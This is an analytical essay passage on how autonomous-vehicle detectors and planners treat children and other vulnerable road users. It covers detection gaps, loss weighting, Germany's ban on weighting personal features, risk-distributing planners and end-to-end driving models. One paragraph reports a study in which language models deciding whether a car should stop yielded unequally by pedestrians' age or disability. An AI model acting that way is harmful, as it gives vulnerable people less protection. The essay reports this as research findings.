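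Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to an earlier stage of research. Her example was a set of studies in which rats received dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists had to judge from slides whether a rat's liver had a tumour, and they disagreed on borderline slides. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours risks too much regulation, and leaving them out risks too little protection. These judgements become part of the data before anyone calculates a probability, so a decision maker who receives only the probability cannot undo them.

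Detector tests depend on such judgements, including the 50-pixel limit, the amount of overlap that counts as a hit, and how annotators should label a teenager. Each choice affects how often the test records a missed child, but none of them is visible in a confidence score of 0.04. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not take the place of evidence. For a detector, this means that the harm to children is a good reason to collect more pictures of them and to test on them more strictly, but not to report a probability of 0.30 for a figure that the detector estimates is 4% likely to be a child.

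### Changing the training or the test

One upstream remedy is to train on more children. They made up just 2.9% of the labelled people in the images that Li and colleagues used. Brandão foresees obstacles to collecting more, because street images with recognisable children raise privacy problems and some countries may restrict photographing them. Another remedy gives the existing pictures of children more weight in training:

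$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, and wᵢ is its weight, which could be k for a child and 1 for everything else. With k = 10, missing one child adds as much to the training loss as missing ten adults.

The weight has a side effect on the probabilities. Take a figure that is either a child or background. If an unweighted network would correctly have reported p, a standard network trained with weight k will tend towards

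$$p' = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

With k = 10, a true probability of 0.05 becomes 0.34. This may be useful if perception must decide alone, because it raises children above the threshold. But if the planner has its own loss for hitting a child, the system counts the child's importance twice and brakes too often for bags. Engineers can reverse the formula before passing the probability to the planner, or recalibrate on fresh images. Either correction preserves any improvement in the network's ability to tell children from the background. Engineers could test for such an improvement by comparing miss rates at the same false-alarm rate, because a network that has only become more confident about everything small will do no better on that comparison.

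Chen and Grant give some evidence that such changes can work. They added a fairness penalty to the training loss of a YOLOX detector and generated extra training images for groups it handled badly. The gap between the detector's accuracy on men by day and on women at night fell from 35 to 18 points, while overall accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.1%. They made both changes together, so the result does not show which one helped. Darkness probably contributed more to the original gap than gender did, since Li and colleagues found a gender difference of only about three points at night. It is unclear whether the method would help as much with children.

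Regulators and consumer groups can test the car and leave the method to the manufacturer. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sends a child-sized dummy into the road from behind parked cars and gives points according to how much the car slows down. The US standard FMVSS 127, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, has a similar test in which a dummy crosses from the right and the car, travelling at up to 50 km/h, must not touch it. A manufacturer can pass with a better detector, a lower threshold or quicker brakes. A car that suppresses braking, as Uber's did, will fail even if it recognises the child.

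These tests provide little evidence about the gap found in the image studies. The dummy comes into view only when the car is near, so it fills a large part of the picture, whereas detectors have trouble with small figures. It also runs upright, at a set speed, and looks much the same each time. The US standard tests the running child only in daylight, although detectors miss the most children at night. A test with a small, unobstructed dummy far away in the dark would come closer to testing the weakness those studies measured.

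### Changing what the car does with a doubtful detection

A downstream remedy is to lower the detection threshold near schools. For the largest YOLOv12 model, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 removed nearly a third of the misses, though Khoshkdahan and colleagues do not report how many false alarms this would add. The change requires no label for children and no new training. However, a lower threshold can't recover a child for whom the detector produced no box. If the planner already receives probabilities, it can correct them for the number of children near a school, as in the earlier playground example, without a separate threshold. The car can also slow down, which protects children it has not detected yet.

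Some remedies do need the label. In Aly and ElAarag's system, a camera at a crossing extends the pedestrian signal by three seconds when it detects a child, an elderly person or a person with a disability and less than four seconds remain. In 10,000 simulated crossings, the system reduced the share of people still in the road when the signal ended from 9.1% to 2.6%, and extended the signal in only 12.1% of crossings. The simulated pedestrians were elderly people, wheelchair users and other adults, so the benefit for children is untested. Mistaking an adult for a child does little harm here, because it only gives the adult three extra seconds to cross.

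A label can also make a decision worse. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a personal detail, such as "child" or "elderly", to 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, then had four language models decide whether the car should stop. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 stopped almost every time. Mistral stopped less often for several groups defined by age or disability, and Qwen-3's decisions varied with every kind of detail, including age. These are old models, three of them small, and none was driving a car. But because every description stated that a pedestrian was about to cross, the unequal treatment arose entirely in the decision, and better detection of children would not have changed it.

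### Scoring a missed child by its effect on the plan

Ordinary miss rates give a child on the far pavement the same importance as a child in front of the bumper. Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan. They trained a planner on recorded human driving. Given a map and the objects around the car, it outputs a probability for each place the car could be over the next few seconds. The researchers run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and add up the differences between the two forecasts:

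$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{t} \sum_{x} p_t(x)\,\ln\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

Here pₜ(x) is the probability that the car will be at place x at time t if it plans with the true objects, and qₜ(x) is the corresponding probability if it plans with the detected objects. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and PKL stands for planning KL-divergence. A perfect detector scores zero. In a survey, people chose which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, and their choices agreed with PKL more often than with the nuScenes detection score.

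In this invented example, the car can only brake or drive on. The last column uses the losses from the example of the child and the bag, 10,000 for hitting a child and 50 for a hard stop.

| Error | Chance of braking with true objects | Chance of braking with detected objects | Divergence | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a child in the lane | 90% | 5% | 2.4 | about 8,500 |
| Misses a child on the far pavement | 6% | 5% | 0.001 | about 0 |
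| Reports a person who isn't there | 5% | 90% | 2.0 | about 43 |

The divergence is correctly close to zero for an error that barely changes the plan. But it is nearly as large for the imaginary person as for the missed child, because it measures how much the plan changes, not how the change affects anyone. Adding the losses makes the missed child about 200 times as serious as the imaginary person. The detector's developers would then have to agree on those losses with the planner's developers, much as Rudner would have expected.

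The scores also depend on the planner. A planner trained on people who drive past schools without slowing down hardly reacts to a child on the pavement, so a detector that misses the child is barely penalized. An ordinary miss rate for children would count that error in full. Researchers could use the original nuScenes labels to report both measures by age and check whether a detector that improves on one is getting worse on the other.

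## Germany's ban on weighing personal features, and planners that distribute risk

A detector that misses children more often than adults protects children less, usually without anyone intending it. German law addresses a deliberate version of this problem, in which a car's designers value one person's life above another's. The law applies to the planner, which must ignore certain differences between people.

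### From the 2017 rule to the 2021 law

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), fourteen experts from fields including law, philosophy, theology, engineering and consumer protection. For accidents that a car can no longer avoid, Rule 9 of the commission's 20 rules strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

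The commission drew on a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court about shooting down hijacked aircraft. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that treats them as mere instruments. The commission thought a general policy of minimising injuries could be different, provided it lowers everyone's risk equally before anyone knows who will be hurt. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. But its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them.

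They did agree on the ban on selecting people by their features. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) asked one member, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, whether a car should hit a child or an older person. TUM published the interview, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, under the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

In 2021 Germany's parliament wrote a version of the rule into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. The official text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), applies the section to vehicles that drive themselves within an approved area and requires them to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If every option would harm some legally protected interest, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger a human life, it must provide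 for "no further weighting on the basis of personal features". The ban kept its 2021 wording when parliament last amended the act, on 12 May 2026. Other parts of the section have changed, for example to accept vehicles approved under a 2022 EU regulation.

The law is narrower than the rule. It prohibits only weighting people by personal features, while the rule prohibits any distinction, which taken literally would stop a car from using a person's age even to estimate how badly an impact would injure them. The law also omits the rule's ban on offsetting victims, so it does not settle whether a car may endanger one person to spare two. It does not list personal features, and it applies only once a danger to life is unavoidable, so as worded it allows a car to give a child extra room in ordinary traffic.

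### What the Moral Machine measured

Many people would make the distinction that Germany prohibits. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) describes a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes. Visitors chose whether the car would stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness, social status and number, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

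| Group that respondents preferred to spare | Difference in probability of being spared (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 58 |
| More people over fewer | 51 |
| Young over old | 49 |
| People crossing legally over those crossing illegally | 35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 35 |
| Fit over less fit | 16 |
| Women over men | 12 |

When the choice was between young and old, respondents spared the young about three times in four, though less often in a group of mostly Asian countries. Awad and colleagues pointed out that the preference for the young conflicts with Germany's rule 9, and warned policymakers who give children no special status to expect a strong public reaction if a car sacrifices a child.

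That is a reason to explain the rule well, but a weak reason to drop it. The respondents chose to take part, and most were young men with a university education. The survey gave them no way to ask for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray (2020) added that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, and most people chose it. The method that produced a preference for the young also produced one for people of high social status, which hardly anyone wants in a car's software. Relying on the first result while rejecting the second requires a moral argument that the survey does not provide.

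Respondents also knew who would die in each scenario, whereas a planner never has that information. It has only a probability that a shape is a person, a probability that the person will step into the road, and a rough estimate of the injury. The Ethics Commission noted that cars could not yet reliably assess the effects of a crash. A planner mostly distributes risk among people, long before any crash is certain.

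### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner around that decision. The software generates many possible paths for the next two seconds, calculates the risk that each path creates for every road user, and sorts the paths into four levels. A path is in the top level, "valid", if the car can physically drive it, it leads to no predicted collision, and its risk stays below a maximum acceptable value. From the highest level that contains any paths, the planner chooses the one with the lowest value on its cost function.

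The maximum can rule out a manoeuvre. If the risk of overtaking a cyclist exceeds it and the risk of staying behind does not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. The maximum can't be zero, because a car allowed no risk could never move. The team left it to society to decide the figure.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, R = p × H. A neural network predicts where each road user may go, as a spread of positions around a most likely path, and p is the chance that the car's path meets one of them. H runs from 0 to 1 and is the estimated probability of a serious injury. To estimate it, the planner first calculates how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed:

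$$\Delta v = \frac{M}{m+M}\,u$$

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_1\Delta v+c_{\text{area}}-c_0)}}$$

In this formula, m is the mass of the person, or of the vehicle they are in, and M is the mass of the other road user. The planner calculates u, the speed at which the two meet, from their speeds and the angle between their directions. The team fitted the constants c to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for people without that protection. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. The planner therefore treats the collision as far more harmful to the pedestrian, without giving the pedestrian's life any extra value.

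The team left age and gender out of H, citing ethics committees and the law. This goes further than Germany's Road Traffic Act requires, since estimating an injury is different from valuing a life. If the same impact injures a frail 80-year-old more severely than a healthy adult, the planner underestimates the older person's risk, and the error affects every later calculation. Including a child's weight would make almost no difference, because for a 25-kilogram child the formula gives a change of speed of 9.8 instead of 9.5 metres per second.

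Each path then gets one risk value per road user, the highest that the person faces at any moment along it. The planner combines these values into a cost:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i (1-r_i)R_i \;+\; w_E\,D \;+\; w_M\,(\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$$

Here n is the number of road users. The first term is their average risk, and minimising it minimises total risk. D is the average difference in risk between two road users, so the second term favours equality. The third term favours the worst-off, because it depends on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The exponent γ shrinks this term so it doesn't dominate the others. The weights w set how much each principle counts.

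The number rᵢ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, expresses responsibility. The planner counts less of a person's risk if that person caused it, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. The team wanted to be fair and to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop.

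The formula above corrects the one in the 2022 paper, which did not divide the deduction for responsibility by n. Without that division, if there are four road users and r = 0.5, someone's risk enters the first term with a minus sign, so the planner could lower that cost by endangering them. The paper states that the planner must never seek to do this. Everyone on the team shared that value, but the mistake was in the algebra, where a reader could find it. Geisslinger later added the division.

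The planner scores each valid path by adding penalties for delay and discomfort to its risk. If no valid path remains, it ignores delay and discomfort and scores paths by risk alone. By contrast, Uber's software in Tempe kept its limits on braking and jerk in an emergency.

### Two weightings, two paths

In an invented example, the car is passing a cyclist while another car approaches. Path A keeps close to the cyclist and path B swings out towards the oncoming car.

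| | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 2% × 0.5 = 0.010 | 1% × 0.2 = 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Path B | 1.2% × 0.5 = 0.006 | 4% × 0.2 = 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The greatest possible harm is 0.5 on both paths, so the third term does not affect the choice. For simplicity, the example leaves out the risk to the car's own passengers. Path A has a slightly lower total risk than Path B but divides it less equally, with the cyclist bearing five times as much as the driver.

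| Weights | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for total risk, 0.1 for equality | 0.0062 | 0.0065 | A |
| 0.8 for total risk, 0.2 for equality | 0.0064 | 0.0060 | B |
| 0.8 and 0.2, and the cyclist ran a red light (r = 0.5) | 0.0044 | 0.0048 | A |

A small change in the weights moves the car by perhaps a metre and shifts risk from one person to another. A bystander would not recognise this as a moral decision, but the weights are explicit enough for people to argue about it.

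According to a later account, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The example supports the second point, since total risk favours A and equality favours B. Adding the principles together settles such a conflict only after someone has chosen their weights, and the 2022 paper weighted them all equally.

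A third path would be to slow down and stay behind the cyclist. It would probably do better than A and B on every risk term, so whether the car takes it depends on how heavily the planner penalizes delay and on the maximum acceptable risk. Those two settings may well affect cyclists more than the balance between total risk and equality does.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, many designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the automated car's own risk, and with a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks each planner produced, theirs exposed the car's occupants to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but pedestrians and cyclists to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than anyone else, because a collision does them more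 harm. The other road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car, so the team left out responsibility.

Geisslinger later took the weights from an online survey. Respondents chose between pairs of outcomes, knowing only each person's chance of a collision and the harm they would suffer. The 247 usable respondents, mostly men in their twenties, gave on average 53% of the weight to total risk, 35% to the worst-off and 12% to equality. The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 81% of respondents, compared with about 7% for random answers. Unlike the Moral Machine, this survey could not reveal a preference for the young, because respondents never learned anyone's age.

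With those weights, the same 2,000 scenarios produced these totals of harm, adding up H over all collisions:

| What the planner minimised | The car's occupants | Everyone else | Of these, vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| The car's own risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
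| Greatest possible harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, with the survey's weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

The planner that optimised only for the worst-off caused more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish one. It ignores probability, so it will choose a likely collision over a slightly worse one that would almost never happen. The full mixture was hardly better for vulnerable road users than minimising total risk alone (1.50 against 1.58), a difference far smaller than one serious injury. Most of the improvement over the selfish planner came from counting other people's risk at all.

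These totals come from only a few collisions, in scenarios where nobody else brakes or swerves, so they are a poor guide to real casualties. TUM (2023) reported that the planner had run only in simulation so far and that researchers would next test it on the road in a vehicle called EDGAR.

### Later planners

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the automated car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may calculate that it has enough room, but the other driver does not know where the car is going. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's next move.

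They compared three versions in 683 simulated scenarios at a T-junction, at a merge and on a US motorway. One minimised the car's own risk, another the risk to others, and a third the average of the two. The averaging version raised the car's own risk by 7% to 9% compared with the first version, and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8% to 22%. The version that minimised only the risk to others performed worst overall, because it put its own car in considerable danger without consistently making anyone else safer. The averaging version merged into a narrow gap when other road users could predict the car well, and otherwise waited for a wider one.

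The researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. The scenarios also show little about pedestrians. But the approach suggests a way to give children more room without valuing them more than adults. If a child is worse than an adult at predicting what a car will do, the planner would assign the child a higher risk and keep further away.

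Other planners replace weights with a ranking. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes one that ranks road users and reduces the risk to the highest-ranked first. The ranking is strict, as in nuTonomy's rulebooks. Whether such a planner would be legal in Germany depends on whom it ranks highest. Putting children above adults would break the ban once a danger to life became unavoidable. Putting pedestrians above car occupants may not, because it ranks people by how they are travelling.

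### Equal weights or equal protection

The European Commission Expert Group's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) recommends that automated cars redress inequalities in vulnerability, something equal weights do not guarantee. The cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them a similar level of protection to other road users. Part of the case for this is that people on foot create little of the danger on the road. As Geisslinger and colleagues note, there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles.

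Equal weights give a pedestrian some extra care, because H is higher for someone without a vehicle body, but they can still leave that person with most of the risk, as on path A. Equal weighting counts a given amount of risk the same whoever bears it, whereas equal protection means that people end up with similar risks. The two conflict when protecting the cyclist raises the driver's risk by more than it lowers the cyclist's. On path B, the cyclist's risk falls by 0.004 and the driver's rises by 0.006. Someone who thinks the driver should accept this because they brought a car to the road is making a claim about fairness, which no estimate of injury can replace.

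Germany's commission endorsed both ideas. Its rule 5 calls for cars that drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, while rule 9 forbids distinctions based on personal features. The two rules are compatible for most pedestrians, because being on foot is not a personal feature. They are harder to reconcile for a wheelchair user, because a car that leaves more room because this person cannot jump aside protects a vulnerable road user but also distinguishes by physical constitution.

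Most of the conflict disappears because Rule 9 and the law don't apply until an accident or a danger to life is unavoidable. By then, a car has lost most of its opportunities to protect anyone, such as slowing down early and leaving more room. A planner of Geisslinger's type already switches to another cost function when no valid path remains, so it could follow the same boundary by giving vulnerable people extra protection before the switch and weighing everyone equally after it.

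### Using a child's age without valuing it

A planner that ignores age can treat children worse than adults. A child who dashes into the road breaks a traffic rule, and the responsibility term would give less weight to the child's risk, just as it would to an adult's. German civil law generally does not hold children under ten liable for damage in accidents with motor vehicles. To make the same allowance, the planner would have to distinguish children from adults.

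German traffic law requires the distinction too. Section 3(2a) of the Road Traffic Regulations obliges drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children, older people and people who need help, to rule out endangering them. In the Road Traffic Act, the numbered item that bans weighting also requires driverless vehicles to obey the rules that apply to drivers. A manufacturer must therefore build a vehicle that either recognises children or drives near everyone as if they were children.

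The software needs the child's age to predict movement, but must not use it to weigh the child's risk against other people's. A learned representation cannot enforce that separation by itself. If the representation can be used to predict a child's dash, it differs between children and adults, and a planner that reads it can pick up the difference. Erasing the difference would also spoil the prediction.

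Engineers could instead give the planner only the forecast paths and the estimated harm. This works if the planner has a fixed, written cost function like Geisslinger's, which has no term for age. A planner that learned its cost function could still infer who is likely to be a child. Suppose 10% of the pedestrians on a street are children, and the forecast shows a high chance of running into the road for 80% of the children and 5% of the adults. A pedestrian with that forecast then has a 64% chance of being a child (0.08/(0.08 + 0.045)). The planner could learn to swerve away from that pattern more sharply than the collision risk justifies, which would amount to a hidden weight on age.

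The separation therefore has to be in how the planner uses the information. In the loss q × s × w, a child's age may change the collision probability q and perhaps the severity s, but not the moral weight w. If q and s are the same for a child and an adult, swapping the two should not change the car's choice.

### What a regulator could check

A car's behavior often doesn't reveal how its planner weighs the people at risk. In the invented cases below, the car can steer left and endanger a child or right and endanger an adult, with equally severe injuries. One planner weighs both people equally, and the other gives the child a weight of 1.5.

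| Chance of hitting the child if the car goes left | Chance of hitting the adult if it goes right | Equal weights | Child weighted 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | Right | Right |
| 50% | 60% | Left | Right |
| 20% | 60% | Left | Left |

Only the middle row reveals the extra weight. In the top row, a car that steers towards the adult may have judged the child more likely to be hit. If the adult's chance of being hit is 60%, the planners differ only when the child's is between 40% and 60%. With a weight of 1.1, that range shrinks to about 55% to 60%. Real crashes of this kind are too rare to provide enough cases near the balance point, so a regulator would need to simulate many of them, and would have to know or set the probabilities that the planner receives.

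Probing the network for age would help less, because prediction legitimately needs that information. A better test would be to change the age information inside the planner while holding the forecast and estimated harm fixed, and check whether the chosen path changes.

The Road Traffic Act does not prescribe such a test. The manufacturer has to make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e, describe the system, and show the Federal Motor Transport Authority how it carried out its risk assessment. The authority grants an operating permit if the vehicle meets the technical requirements and the manufacturer has made the declaration. The act also requires the vehicle's keeper to store 13 kinds of data in accidents, near misses and evasive manoeuvres. The list includes position, speed, acceleration, weather and the software version, but not the labels the perception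 system assigned to people, the forecast paths, or the paths the planner rejected.

An investigator could use the listed data to establish that a car swerved, but not whether its software had classified one of the people as a child. If the data also included the perception system's object list, the movement forecasts and the planner's score for each candidate path, the investigator could rerun the decision with the ages swapped. NHTSA has asked Waymo for planned paths and predicted movements near school buses, which suggests that manufacturers can supply much of this.

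Even a perfect audit of the planner would miss differences that arise earlier, in detection. If a car protected only the people it detected in a single image, then at the average miss rates Li and colleagues measured, a child would get about three-quarters of an adult's protection, much as if the planner had given the child a weight of 0.74. The law prohibits a manufacturer from writing that weight into the choice between two lives, but that ban does not limit the gap in detection.

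## Driving models trained end to end

A regulator can check for a forbidden weight on age only if the car has a planner with weights to inspect, and many newer driving systems have no such planner. An end-to-end model is a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path, without hand-written rules between its parts. Its makers don't have to decide whether to include "child" as a category, because perception doesn't have to pass a list of labels to a planner. The model may still drive differently around children, depending on what its training rewarded.

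### How training shapes what the network perceives

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small research model whose steps are easy to follow. A pretrained vision network turns the picture from one front camera into a grid of visual tokens, each a list of numbers. Another token, the query, starts with the car's recent motion and route instruction (left, right or straight on), then takes in information from the visual tokens over four rounds. The model uses the finished query to generate possible paths, score each one and pick the best. It never outputs labels for other road users or forecasts of where they will go.

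The first stage of training is imitation. In its simplest form, the loss is the average squared distance between the model's path and the path a human driver took:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert \pi(f(x_i)) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Here xᵢ is the sensor data at recorded moment i, f(xᵢ) is the shared representation, π is the part of the network that turns it into a path, and aᵢ is the human driver's path. Training adjusts f and π together, so representing a difference between two scenes in f's output lowers the loss only if that difference helps predict what human drivers did.

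In an invented example, drivers on a street pass adults at 20 mph and children at 16, and one pedestrian in ten is a child. A network that can't tell them apart does best by passing everyone at 19.6 mph, with an average squared error of 1.44. Learning to recognise children removes that error. If only one pedestrian in a hundred is a child, the reduction in error is only 0.16. If drivers pass children at 20 mph too, recognising children doesn't reduce the error, however clearly the camera shows them.

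In a modular system, engineers can train a detector to recognize children even if most drivers ignore them. When a model learns purely by imitating drivers, their priorities also shape its perception. This effect is weaker when the vision network has been pretrained on other images, as it was for Gagvani and colleagues, because the network may already distinguish children from adults.

The second stage is usually reinforcement learning in simulation. A recording can't show what would have happened if the car had braked later, so the model drives in a simulator and a program scores each drive. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely. This can also change what the network represents. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* found that probes predicted surrounding vehicles' behaviour better from a model trained by reinforcement than from one trained by imitation, at every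 time horizon tested. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning penalises collisions, and this information helps the model avoid them.

### Three current designs

Tesla comes closest to a single network from pixels to controls. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), described a network that takes in camera video, maps, navigation, sound and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. By his illustrative count, it reduces about two billion input tokens to two. For debugging, engineers can also have the network output detected vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and descriptions in words. Tesla trains a second network as a simulator, which generates the camera views that would follow each action.

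Tesla began releasing FSD v15 to customers on 21 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that this version has a new vision encoder trained on millions of internet videos, and that the model that steers the car also draws the view of the road on the driver's screen. Tesla reports a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, but Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company has not published the starting figure.

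Waymo keeps structured outputs inside a jointly trained model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two encoders. One combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are learned representations with no fixed labels. The other is a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text and interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. During training, error signals pass back through all these parts. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, says that "end-to-end" describes a way of training and is compatible with separate modules.

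Waymo's cars also have a separate validation layer. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Nvidia introduced a third design in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, a vision-language model reads the camera images, the car's past motion and a text prompt, then writes a "Chain of Causation" that links a driving decision to its causes. A second network, the action expert, generates the path. The language model learns from reference explanations, while the action expert learns by flow matching. Training mixes a recorded action a with random noise ε in proportion t, and teaches the network the direction from the noise to the action:

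$$z_t = (1-t)\,\varepsilon + t\,a, \qquad v^{*} = a - \varepsilon$$

Here zₜ is the mixture and v* is the direction the network should output. When driving, the network starts from noise and moves step by step towards a plausible action. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests a newer version, Alpamayo 1.5, on 16 images from four cameras covering a second and a half.

| | Tesla | Waymo | Alpamayo |
|---|---|---|---|
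| What the path is generated from | Learned representation | Learned representation, objects and attributes | Internal states for the images, past motion and written reasoning |
| What an engineer can read | Optional detections, text and a rendered scene | Objects, attributes and predicted movements | A written explanation |
| Where designers can express a value | Training data and rewards | Training data, rewards and the validation layer | Examples of driving and of reasoning |

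### The case for training the parts together

In a 2025 post headed "Why end-to-end?", Elluswamy wrote that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that it is "easier to learn them from data". The blogger qwagrox reproduces the passage in *Introduction*. Understanding AI quotes a talk in which he made the point more mildly, calling it "really difficult" to codify values, and recalled that Tesla had used a modular approach because it was easier to debug.

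The post also argues that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined. A fixed interface discards information, as in the earlier example of the fleet whose planner received only the label "bag". When the parts train together, the error from a bad path reaches the vision network, which can learn to keep the information the path depended on. Elluswamy accepts that engineers could pass probabilities between modules but doubts that this works well in practice.

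Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, largely agrees about the information. He told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. This is a strong argument for passing learned representations between the parts, but it is no reason to remove the object list, and Waymo's model passes on both.

Elluswamy also argues that a programmer would struggle to write rules for every trade-off a car faces, while human drivers handle them easily and leave many examples to learn from. In one of his examples, a car can either drive through a large puddle or enter the oncoming lane, which is usually dangerous, but the car's view extends far enough to show that the lane is empty. In another, a car waits for a flock of chickens to cross, including a straggler. Teslarati quotes him as calling these "mini-trolley problems" and concluding that, with human data, "the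 robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value".

The puddle example supports only part of that conclusion. Most drivers would make the same choice and would probably defend it. The data are a worse guide when people drive in ways they would not defend. Someone who speeds past a school may sincerely think that cars should slow down there, but a recording captures only the speed.

### Habits that nobody endorsed

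Suppose that drivers in the recordings stop for 80% of pedestrians but only 60% of wheelchair users. A model trained with squared error to predict a single path may average stopping and driving on, and produce a speed that hardly any driver chose. Methods such as flow matching avoid this by learning the range of human actions, but a model that learned the range perfectly would also stop for the two groups at the same unequal rates. This can happen even if nobody labels the wheelchairs, because the imitation loss trains the network to detect them and to stop less often for their users.

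Yoldas and colleagues warned that language models can inherit human drivers' biases in yielding. A driving model trained by imitation can learn the same biases more directly, because it learns from recordings of drivers yielding. Leaving "wheelchair" or "child" out of a list of labels would not help, since the network learns from pictures.

Faisal reports that US regulators are reviewing a petition about whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones, and that v15 is supposed to drive at more natural speeds there. If the cars do speed, they may be imitating human drivers, but they could also be missing a sign or following a speed setting, and an outside observer couldn't tell which. "Natural" is an ambiguous goal near a school because the speed that feels natural to drivers may be above the limit.

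A company can choose to train its model only on careful drivers, but someone then has to define careful driving. Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because someone has to decide how heavily to penalize a collision compared with a delay or a rough stop. Waymo uses a separate model, the Critic, to evaluate driving for safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Waymo says that it generates better alternatives to the driving the Critic flags and trains on those, and that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manually driven data. The more a company relies on such methods, the more its model's values come from the scoring rather than from ordinary drivers. Learning from data therefore postpones much of the work of codifying values until someone has to write the scoring rules.

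That lets designers correct mistakes the model learned by imitation. They could set the same penalty for failing to yield to any pedestrian, or a higher one for passing children at speed. The higher penalty requires the scoring program to identify children, which it can do in a simulator from the scene's description, even if the driving model has no such label.

### Emergencies that are rare in the data

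Near-collisions with children are so rare in ordinary driving that they contribute little to a loss averaged over millions of moments. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) shows how training can fail as a result, using an example from simulation. A car turned at night, and by the time its headlights revealed a pedestrian, it had not learned to brake because the situation was unlike any in its training data.

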